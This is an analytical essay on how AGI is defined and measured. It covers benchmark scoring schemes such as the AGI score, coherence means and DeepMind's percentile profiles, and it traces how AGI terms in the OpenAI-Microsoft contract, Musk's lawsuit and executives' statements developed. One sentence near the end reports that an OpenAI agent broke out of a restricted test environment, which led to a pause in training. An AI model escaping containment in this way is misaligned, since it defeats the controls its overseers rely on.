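A system better than 95% of specialists would probably fall short of Amodei's definition of powerful AI. In a field with 10,000 specialists, 500 would still be at least as good as the system, and prize winners would probably be among them. Amodei also wants a model that can work for weeks like a smart employee, who would remember corrections. But a system that failed his definition could still have enormous effects if a company ran a million copies of it. The copies would also share the system's weakness, so they might all make the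 same mistake in drafting leases at the same time. Genewein and colleagues think that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, even if it were no better than the experts.

Suleyman might see the inability to learn as an advantage. He worries that people would have to keep re-establishing control over a system that constantly improves itself, and a system that cannot learn would stay much the same from week to week. But it would make a poor personal agent for Meta's users if it kept forgetting what they had told it.

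The law firm could try to solve the problem by changing the harness so that the system saved each correction in a file and read the file before starting work. The model would be unchanged. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, so the file would count if the developer had included it. If the system then drafted the next lease correctly, a tester who required lasting learning would have less reason to fail it. But the tester would still need to check whether the system had learned to draft leases or could only repeat the corrections in its file.

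## AGI as a profile of human mental abilities

DeepMind's levels specify how well a system has to perform but not which tasks it has to do. Psychologists have faced a similar problem for more than a century. They can't test a child on everything, so they choose tasks that represent the main mental abilities. Two projects now apply this approach to AI. *A Definition of AGI* combines the results into a single score, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* compares a system with people on each ability separately.

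### General intelligence in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. A pupil with a large vocabulary, for example, is likely to be better than average at number puzzles. Spearman suggested that a single quantity, which he called *g* for general intelligence, explained the pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that one factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences between people's scores on a varied set of tests. This factor also helps predict how well people do at school and at work.

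That leaves about half of the differences unexplained, so psychologists also look for groups of tests on which the same people do well. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges the results in three layers. The top layer is *g*, and the second consists of broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and processing speed. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones in the third layer, such as remembering which name goes with which face. Most major IQ tests now follow this theory.

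Two of the broad abilities are fluid intelligence, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is knowledge and skill gained from experience. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) summarises how these change with age: fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier, while knowledge holds steady for longer. A woman of 65 may therefore know far more than her granddaughter but be slower to solve a new kind of puzzle.

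Psychologists agree that the correlations exist but disagree about their cause. Some think *g* is a real property of the brain, such as how fast or efficiently it works. Others think different tests draw on overlapping mental processes, or that growth in one ability improves others. A child who reads well, for instance, learns more words, which makes further reading easier. On the last two views, *g* summarises a person's abilities without causing them.

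All of these explanations depend on how people are built and develop, so they give no reason to expect the same correlations in machines. Someone who can solve calculus problems can nearly always remember what a colleague told them yesterday, but in 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 could solve such problems and had no lasting memory of earlier conversations. An examiner can therefore test a person on a few abilities and make a reasonable guess about the rest, but has to test a machine on each ability that matters.

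### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* has 33 authors, led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. They include Kevin McGrew, a specialist in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and Gary Marcus, who later doubted that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. The paper defines AGI as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test covers ten domains derived from the theory's broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

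| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying more | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a tin are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
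| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Describe the main conflict in a film shown last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
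| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 received full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people know. It received two of the four points for induction (working out a rule from examples) and none for adaptation. Hendrycks and colleagues test adaptation with a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer the rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

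The list of domains makes it harder for a company to choose flattering tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the score with fixing its domains in advance, based on a theory older than the argument about AGI. If a new model has poor long-term memory, nobody can drop that domain to improve its score. Some choices don't follow from the theory, however. Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the body, and they accept that other weights for the ten domains could be reasonable.

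The score is less precise than it looks. It is based on task descriptions with examples, and anyone may grade a system using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders to publish their own estimates, and they leave readers to judge whether each is reasonable. Two careful graders could therefore disagree about whether a model deserves 55 or 60, though they would be more likely to agree that a model with no lasting memory falls short of 100.

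It is also unclear how many educated adults would score 100. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and an integral from a calculus course. A historian who has forgotten her school chemistry would probably lose points. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the test, not merely someone with a degree. But they didn't give the full set of tests to a sample of people, so this human standard isn't based on measured scores.

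The score of 57 is for a model from August 2025 and is a poor guide to current systems. The project website for *A Definition of AGI* gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In October 2025 Adam Khoja, one of the paper's 33 authors, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The forecast appeared in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an essay he wrote with a journalist (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). They expected ordinary engineering to fix most of GPT-5's weaknesses but thought lasting memory would need a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models. Khoja later said that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast, but he gave no new score.

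### Combining ten scores into one

The AGI score is the arithmetic mean of a system's scores in ten domains, so a point gained in one domain makes up for a point lost in another. GPT-5's ten scores add up to 57 out of a possible 100, which gives it an AGI score of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this score can mislead, because a system could reach 90% with no ability to store memories, a condition they compare to amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

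A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, penalizes low scores much more heavily. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, so its geometric mean is zero. If it had scored a single point there, its arithmetic mean would have risen from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would have risen from zero to 49%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. He uses a formula that includes both kinds of mean:

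M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and the exponent p controls how much strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches zero. Lower values of p give more weight to the weakest domains.

| Exponent | Name of the mean | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with one point for memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
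| 1 | Arithmetic | 57% | 58% |
| 0 | Geometric | 0% | 49% |
| −1 | Harmonic | 0% | 37% |
| Approaching −∞ | Lowest score | 0% | 10% |

Fourati calculates the mean for every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results. He calls a system coherent if its mean stays high across that range. GPT-4 scores 7% on his measure and GPT-5 scores 24%.

His calculation has a technical weakness. He replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to stop the formula from failing, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% when the true value is zero. A replacement 100 times smaller would have given about 10%. The replacement affects the final figure less. Using a true zero and the scores in the table above gives about 22% instead of 24%.

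Fourati's measure heavily penalizes a single gap. If any domain score is zero, the mean is also zero for every exponent from −1 to 0, which is half of the range. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero for memory storage would have an AGI score of 90 but about 36% on this measure.

This may be too harsh if other abilities can compensate for the missing one. A translator who is losing her hearing can still use her other skills in written work, but a nurse who remembers nothing from one shift to the next is dangerous even if he is good at arithmetic. Fourati argues that mental abilities mostly can't compensate for one another, because reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory. But those findings come from people, and engineers can sometimes get around a machine's weakness in ways that a person can't, so the right exponent probably differs from one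 job to another.

Fourati compares his scores with results from other tests to support his measure. His 24% for GPT-5 is close to the 18% that a version of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, and his 7% for GPT-4 is close to its 6% on another difficult test. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests have no common unit. If either test had been slightly easier, the scores would no longer have been close, even though the models were the same.

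Strict measures also depend heavily on how the test's makers group abilities. If they had treated memory storage and retrieval as one domain, GPT-5 would have scored 4 out of 20 in it and had no zeros, and its geometric mean across the resulting nine domains would have been 54%. Fourati found a similar effect when he applied the geometric mean within each domain. GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%, mainly because it had no points for adaptation. By the same rule, an educated adult who couldn't judge music at all but had full marks for the rest of auditory processing would get only about 25% for that domain.

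Even an ordinary average depends on which domains it includes. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes another measure of generality based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but leaves out memory and speed because it covers them in a separate measure of performance. If the AGI score also left out its three memory domains and speed, GPT-5 would score 46 out of 60, or 77%. The same test results can therefore give 77%, 57%, 24% or zero, depending on choices that the results can't settle.

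### Whether AI abilities rise and fall together

The choice of formula would matter less if AI models that were good at one thing were usually good at everything else. Krakauer looked for this pattern by treating AI models like people taking a set of tests. He collected published scores on 14 tests for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because companies stop reporting scores on old tests and early models were not tested on the new ones.

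Krakauer's main analysis used the 19 models that had scores on all five tests he considered central, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for as much of the differences between models as possible. One factor accounted for 90% of the differences, compared with 40% to 60% in people.

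Much of this could reflect progress, because companies build each new model to be better than the last at nearly everything. To correct for progress, Krakauer calculated the score a typical model from each release date would get on each test, and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The general factor was then weaker but still accounted for 77% of the differences. Random reshuffling of the data almost never produced a factor as strong.

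The "fall" in Krakauer's title comes from comparing models released around the same time. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one factor accounted for 92% of the differences. Among seven released over the next six months, it accounted for 77%. He attributes the drop to specialisation, as laboratories stopped relying mainly on size and began developing separate methods for reasoning and coding. This is plausible, but two groups of seven models are too small to establish a trend. For the period after September 2024, he had complete data for only four models on four tests. Their scores suggested a second factor, but he says he could not confirm it.

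Krakauer also claims that specialised abilities compete with one another once the general factor is accounted for. When he removed the factor's effect from the five test scores, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the factor gives the five tests almost equal weight, so after he removes it, each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and if one is high, the others must be low on average. With five tests, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25, so the negative average is not evidence that getting better at one task makes a model worse at another.

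Even a strong general factor would not show that any model was general. The factor describes how models differ from one another, so a test on which every model scores zero contributes nothing to it. In a school that doesn't teach Greek, the same pupils might come top in every subject, but none of them would be able to read Greek. Krakauer's tests cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, but not lasting memory or hearing, on which GPT-4 scored zero.

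He also describes an earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found that one factor accounted for about 66% of the differences among 591 models. They preferred to call it "achievement" rather than "intelligence" because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to reason about new problems. Either way, a single score leaves out a good deal about how models differ. *GIM* (2026), which tests models on tasks that combine several mental abilities, found that models with similar overall scores had visibly different strengths across seven categories.

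### Google DeepMind's percentile profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, avoids the problem of choosing a formula by not combining the abilities at all. They give a system a separate result for each of ten mental faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which includes producing speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
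- reasoning
- metacognition, which is monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic faculties at once.

Both projects have ten categories, but they are quite different. Mathematics makes up a tenth of the AGI score but is not a separate faculty in DeepMind's list. Metacognition and attention are faculties for DeepMind but not separate domains in the AGI score. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed across all ten faculties instead of treating it as one of them, because speed depends partly on computer hardware and network connections. A model could therefore improve considerably under one scheme but not the other.

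DeepMind's procedure has three steps. First, testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They should keep the tasks private so that no model can have seen the answers during training, and an independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. Second, a large sample of people, representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Third, the testers work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

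This would provide the measured human baseline that the AGI score lacks. For example, a system might outperform 85% of people in reasoning but only 30% in social cognition. Burnell and colleagues think a system below the median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. They expect a system above the median on all ten to do well in many real situations, but they do not call such a system AGI.

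A system above the median on all ten faculties would have fewer weaknesses than most people, but most people could still be better than it at something. Suppose that people's scores on any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5 and follow the usual bell curve. Only about one person in 11 would then be above the median on all ten. If the system were just above the median on each faculty, it would outperform about half of the sample each time, but not the same half. Only about one person in 11 would be below the median on all ten, so about ten in 11 would be better than the system on at least one faculty.

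Such a result, like any comparison with the median adult, would also provide little evidence about skilled work. Burnell and colleagues mention a higher standard, the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. They say even this would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability. They also accept that researchers still have to find out how well each faculty predicts performance in real work.

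The framework is a plan for measurement, and Burnell and colleagues' published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Many of the necessary tests didn't exist when they wrote it. In March 2026 Google launched a contest to create tests for the five abilities with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. According to the announcement of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, entrants had until 16 April to compete for $200,000 in prizes, and Google planned to name the winners on 1 June. DeepMind's procedure also requires a representative sample of people to take each new test before anyone can use it to place a model on a human scale.

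### Whether the ability belongs to the model or to its harness

A profile also has to describe something, and the two projects differ over what it should describe. The law firm described earlier could make its system remember corrections by having the harness save them in a file, but the model itself would be no better at remembering. The AGI score includes a very similar task, in which a system has to apply a user's preferences and corrections over time without being reminded.

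Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of such arrangements, which they call "capability contortions". Examples include putting a huge amount of text into a model's working memory to make up for its lack of long-term memory, and giving it a search engine because it can't reliably recall what it learned in training. They argue that these methods are expensive, break down over weeks of accumulated work, and make a system look more general than it is. But their score depends on whether a system can do the tasks. If a model with a file of notes applied every correction weeks later, a grader would find it hard to justify giving it no points.

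Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system because that is what people will use, and because companies often keep the inner workings secret, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest of the system. They admit that this makes the intelligence testers attribute to a model depend awkwardly on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, a history test no longer measures what a system remembers if the system can search the internet.

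Their remedy is to give people in the comparison group the same tools. This is fairer, but it doesn't make the conditions equal. A person with a search engine may need ten minutes to read pages that a model reads in seconds, so the tool helps the model more.

Krakauer goes further, arguing that intelligence belongs to the combination of an individual and its tools. He compares testing a modern AI system without tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. This is a reasonable view of what a system can accomplish, but it doesn't address how much the model itself contributes. A company choosing an assistant needs to know how the whole system performs, while a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method improved memory needs to keep the harness fixed and change only the model. Both need to know from the test report which model and harness were used,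 because Astra's very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model.

### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

The most serious objection to both projects is that, as with the bar exam, a test that works well for people may measure something else in a machine. Repeating a list of digits is hard for people because they can hold only a few items in mind, so the length of the list they can repeat indicates their working memory. For a language model, the digits are part of the input text. GPT-4 received full marks for working memory with text and none with sounds or pictures.

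Results on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test, show how large the problem can be. The person taking the test sees a grid of shapes with one missing and has to work out which shape completes the pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that the models of 2025 did worse than most people when given the puzzles as pictures. When testers described the same puzzles in words, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and did better than most people. In another case, an engineer enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, and the models' performance dropped sharply.

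Khoja and Hiscott take these results as good news for AI, since they suggest that the models could reason well and only had trouble seeing. They may be right about the models, but their explanation supports the objection, because the test, which mainly measures reasoning in people, was largely measuring visual perception in the models. Anyone who had relied on the picture version would have mistaken a problem with perception for a problem with reasoning.

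Hendrycks and colleagues have two replies. They advise testers to reword questions or write new ones of the same kind, in case a model has memorised the answers. They also don't treat success on any particular set of questions as proof of an ability. A model usually has to pass the existing tests for a task, but a grader can still withhold the points if the model fails a better test. Burnell and colleagues add that testers should use several tasks in different formats for each faculty. This would have worked for Raven's matrices, where giving the puzzles in words as well as pictures revealed the problem.

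These replies deal well with memorised answers and misleading formats but are less convincing about what a good score implies. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, the AGI score requires a system to cover all ten domains but not to transfer its abilities to new conditions. A person who sorts cards well after being told only "right" or "wrong" can probably also adjust to a new manager's unspoken preferences. Nobody has shown that an AI system that does well on the test can do the same, and finding out would require comparing its test results with its performance in real work.

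The objection has less force when the task is something people want done. A user doesn't need a theory of human memory to know that a system is useful if it can describe what happened in a meeting last month. Transcribing speech and finding the errors in a letter are also useful in themselves, but repeating digits, completing patterns and pressing a button quickly matter mainly because of what they predict about people. Some scores in a profile built from both kinds of task are therefore easier to trust than others, and GPT-5's zero for memory storage was one of the more trustworthy.

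## Why the laboratories' definitions diverge

The two profiles of mental abilities came from researchers who wanted to measure AI systems. Companies also use the word AGI to state a mission, plan for dangers, attract investors and decide when a contract ends. Their definitions may differ because they serve different purposes. The laboratories may also have inherited their definitions from different research traditions, or each company may prefer whichever definition is most profitable for it. All of these explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

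### Different purposes

If purpose matters most in choosing a definition, a single company should use different definitions in different documents, even when it gains nothing by doing so. Google DeepMind fits this prediction well, since it uses at least two definitions and neither seems to earn it any money. Its safety researchers plan for a system at the 99th percentile of skilled adults because they are concerned with severe harms. Its paper on what might follow AGI uses the median human because it only needs a starting point.

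OpenAI has varied its definition too. Fifteen months after publishing its charter, OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. In the announcement, it described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) described AGI only as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans".

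A system that did most jobs slightly better than the people who now do them would meet the charter's definition but fall far short of Marie Curie. The definition in the court filing doesn't mention any tasks, so taken literally, it includes a chess program. That would be a serious fault in a research test, but this definition was needed only to explain OpenAI's purpose to a judge.

The laboratories' different purposes explain fairly well why their definitions differ, but someone can find a purpose for almost any definition after the fact. This explanation also can't predict what will happen when two companies sign the same contract and want different things from it.

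### Different research traditions

If tradition matters most, researchers from the same background should define AGI in similar ways, and each laboratory should keep its definition over time. In *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, Goldman (2025) reports that, according to Peter Voss, he, Legg and Goertzel used AGI in the early 2000s to mean AI that could learn to "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can". Legg later co-wrote DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which show some continuity with that definition because they also concern mental tasks and include a level called "Competent".

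But even that small group didn't agree for long. The definition Goertzel published with Pennachin in 2007 doesn't mention humans. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI when it published its charter, but he now avoids the term AGI. DeepMind's researchers have used three reference groups in recent papers. Tradition may explain why DeepMind concentrates on mental abilities rather than jobs, but it doesn't explain where any laboratory sets its threshold.

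### Commercial interest and the Microsoft contract

If commercial interest matters most, a company should favour declaring AGI early when it would gain from the declaration and late when it would lose. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is a good test of this because, for several years, the two companies had opposite interests in when AGI was declared.

In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access by determining that OpenAI had achieved AGI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which draws on reporting by The Information. This power was meant to prevent a single profit-driven company from controlling a technology that might change the world. Microsoft could have kept using existing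 models but risked losing later ones, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. OpenAI would therefore have benefited if its board declared AGI early, while Microsoft would have benefited from a delay.

Microsoft had good reason to want lasting rights. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in a 2022 email described by GeekWire that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He was referring to the early personal computer business, in which IBM relied on Microsoft's software and Microsoft became the more powerful company.

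When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a financial test called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits due to its investors. The press first reported this test in December 2024 and put those profits at about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the test as a requirement to generate the money, but the original report, quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), refers to systems with the "ability to generate" it.

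That difference could have moved the date by years. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so it could not soon have met a requirement to earn actual profits. But it could have used a forecast to argue much earlier that a system had the ability to earn them. OpenAI would still have gained from an early declaration, but Microsoft could have delayed one because it had to approve the method of calculation.

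The amount also grew. California Insider describes a Microsoft memo from January 2023 that set a target of $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion. The target would rise with inflation and, from 2025, by another 20% a year. If the test for AGI used this rising target, a system capable of earning Microsoft $100 billion would have met it in 2024 but not in 2026. Four of the 20% increases alone would raise the target to about $190 billion.

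By June 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure itself. Microsoft wanted the AGI clause removed from their contract, and OpenAI refused (Nishant and Gomes, 2025, *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that AGI was close. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called such talk "AGI hype" and proposed a much harder test, world economic growth of 10% a year. Each man took the position that suited his company. The companies discussed replacing AGI in the contract with superintelligence, which would have taken longer to reach. According to Windows Central, Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely and could have sued it for acting in bad faith.

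The two companies reached a new agreement in October 2025 that required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). An amended agreement replaced these terms in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

| What Microsoft had | When it would end under the October 2025 terms | What OpenAI announced in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI | Payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap |
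| A licence to OpenAI's models and products | 2032, even if AGI came first | Still 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or 2030 if that came first | Nothing |
| Exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud | At AGI | OpenAI may use any cloud provider |

Under the October terms, OpenAI still benefited from an early verdict, while Microsoft mostly benefited from a late one. The Decoder had put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%. At that rate, if OpenAI took in $50 billion a year, a verdict one year earlier would have saved OpenAI $10 billion. Microsoft had one small reason to want an early verdict, because until OpenAI declared AGI, the agreement limited the computing power Microsoft could use to build its own AGI with OpenAI's technology.

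The panel was an improvement on letting OpenAI's board decide alone, but OpenAI didn't announce who would choose the experts or what test they would apply. Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* calls the arrangement a likely cause of "a nasty lawsuit". In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Each company therefore had the same interest as before in when AGI was declared.

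The April terms removed most of that conflict. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so neither company could change them by hastening or delaying a declaration of AGI. The announcement doesn't use the word AGI, but Willison infers from the phrase about progress that the AGI clause is no longer in force. His inference is strong for the payments and the product licence, which both have fixed dates, but weaker for the research methods, which the announcement doesn't mention. Brockman's later remark that the trigger no longer applied supports Willison's conclusion.

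### Whether self-interest explains the definitions

A cynic could conclude from this history that the laboratories define AGI in whatever way is profitable. The best evidence for that view is a Wired report, cited by Goldman, that people at OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress might make it harder for the company to declare AGI. A company that only wanted an accurate definition would have had no reason to worry about this.

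But honest groups with different purposes would also define artificial general intelligence differently. A farmer may call it a drought when the soil is too dry for his crops, while a water company waits until its reservoirs are low. An insurer may use the rainfall at a particular weather station because its customers can't dispute the figure. All three could honestly disagree about whether there is a drought this month.

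The dates are also evidence against the cynical reading. OpenAI published the charter's definition more than a year before Microsoft invested, and has kept the wording even though its financial interest in the definition has changed several times. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the company could have saved billions of dollars by getting the panel to verify AGI, but it made no declaration. Brockman welcomed the AGI era in September 2026, when the payments no longer depended on AGI.

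A cynic could reasonably reply that Microsoft or the panel would have resisted an earlier declaration, and that Brockman's announcement helped to sell Astra. Commercial interest clearly shaped the contract's profit threshold and the rules about who would decide. There is much less evidence that it shaped the public definitions, and it can't explain why DeepMind's researchers use several.

### The promise to assist a rival

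OpenAI has made another commitment that depends on the meaning of AGI. In its charter, it promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if the project comes close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI gives the example of a project more likely than not to succeed within two years.

OpenAI doesn't say in the charter who would decide whether this condition applied. Presumably OpenAI would, although the rival would also have to accept its help. Suppose forecasters give a rival a 60% chance of building AI that outperforms people at most office work within two years, but only a 20% chance if manual work counts too. The promise would apply if "economically valuable work" meant only office work, but not if it included manual work.

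In his 2026 essay, Amodei estimates that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. That might fall within the two years in OpenAI's charter, but the estimate isn't a probability, and powerful AI isn't the same thing as the charter's AGI. Before helping Anthropic, OpenAI would also have to accept that the company was careful enough about safety.

This promise gives OpenAI the opposite incentive to the one it had under the early Microsoft contract. A low standard for AGI would have helped free OpenAI from Microsoft if its own models met it, but under the promise it could oblige OpenAI to stop competing if a rival's models met it. If OpenAI adopted Brockman's view that it has already reached AGI, no rival could get there first, so the promise could never apply.

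### AGI in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, had his own reason to want an early date for AGI. In his first suit, in 2024, he described GPT-4, released in 2023, as the world's first AGI and complained that Microsoft now controlled it (Fortune, 2024). If GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft's licence for "pre-AGI" technology arguably didn't cover it. Yet Goldman reports that Musk, speaking about the goal of his company xAI, said AGI might arrive as soon as 2025 or 2026.

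The case tried in federal court in Oakland in 2026 was about whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, a duty to use charitable assets for their stated purpose. OpenAI's stated purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, so AGI was central to the case. But lawyers and witnesses hardly discussed what AGI was, according to The Information. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

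Witnesses could argue about who should control AGI without agreeing on what it was. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Altman testified that OpenAI's founders didn't think any one person should control it. He also testified that Microsoft could sell AGI only to the extent that OpenAI did, so if OpenAI held a system back for safety reasons, Microsoft wouldn't get it either. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, recalled challenging Musk in 2018 because Musk seemed to want to race towards AGI. This testimony makes sense whether AGI means a machine that can do most jobs or one that combines the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach.

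On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he planned to appeal. Because the claims were dismissed as too late, the court did not have to decide whether OpenAI had built AGI or how to determine that.

### How executives talk about the term

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI". PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports that he called AGI "a very sloppy term" in an interview published the same month. He said some people would apply the term to each of the five levels on OpenAI's scale, and he hoped the levels would give a more specific idea of progress.

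Later that year he said that the definition of AGI mostly "doesn't matter", because even the same person often defines it differently (AI Magazine, 2025). The magazine also reports his view that the year in which someone declares AGI matters far less than whether progress continues at the same rate. In August he called AGI "not a super-useful term". Yet OpenAI resisted removing the term from its Microsoft contract that summer, and The Decoder points out that it remained central to deals worth billions.

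Goldman links the wider retreat from the term to the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. The launch may explain why others in the industry became more cautious, but Altman had called the term sloppy seven months earlier. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, gave Goldman a harsher explanation, that Altman was trying to avoid regulation while building ever more powerful models. He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is a drug.

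Tegmark may be right about the motive, but Altman's complaint is accurate, as his own company's varied definitions show. Altman's later language also fits Tegmark's theory poorly, because someone hoping to escape regulators' attention would probably choose a less alarming word than "superintelligence". In February 2026 he predicted that early forms of superintelligence could arrive within a couple of years and called for a global body to coordinate AI governance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*.

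The newer terms are no easier to check. In the same speech, Altman said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's "intellectual capacity" could be inside data centres than outside them, but intellectual capacity has no agreed unit. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* reports his suggestion that AGI may already have arrived and passed with little effect on society. According to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), by July 2026 he thought the world had reached the singularity, a point after which AI transforms the world faster than people can predict.

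Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have also set the narrower goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would define the goal when the time came rather than try to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". It is easier to test a system on one occupation than on all valuable work. But if OpenAI chooses the definition after building the system, it can choose one the system already meets.

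### A limit on how far AI exceeds people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Most definitions of AGI treat human ability as a level for AI to reach, but under this proposal human ability would help set an upper limit.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a proposal for AI laboratories to agree on limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared because a cautious laboratory would otherwise fall behind. The company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when one of its AI agents broke out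 of a restricted test environment. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

A limit of this kind needs a scale, and OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. For each word in a passage (or each fragment of a word, in practice), the tester records the probability p that the model gave to the word that actually came next. For N words:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

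If a model gives the next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

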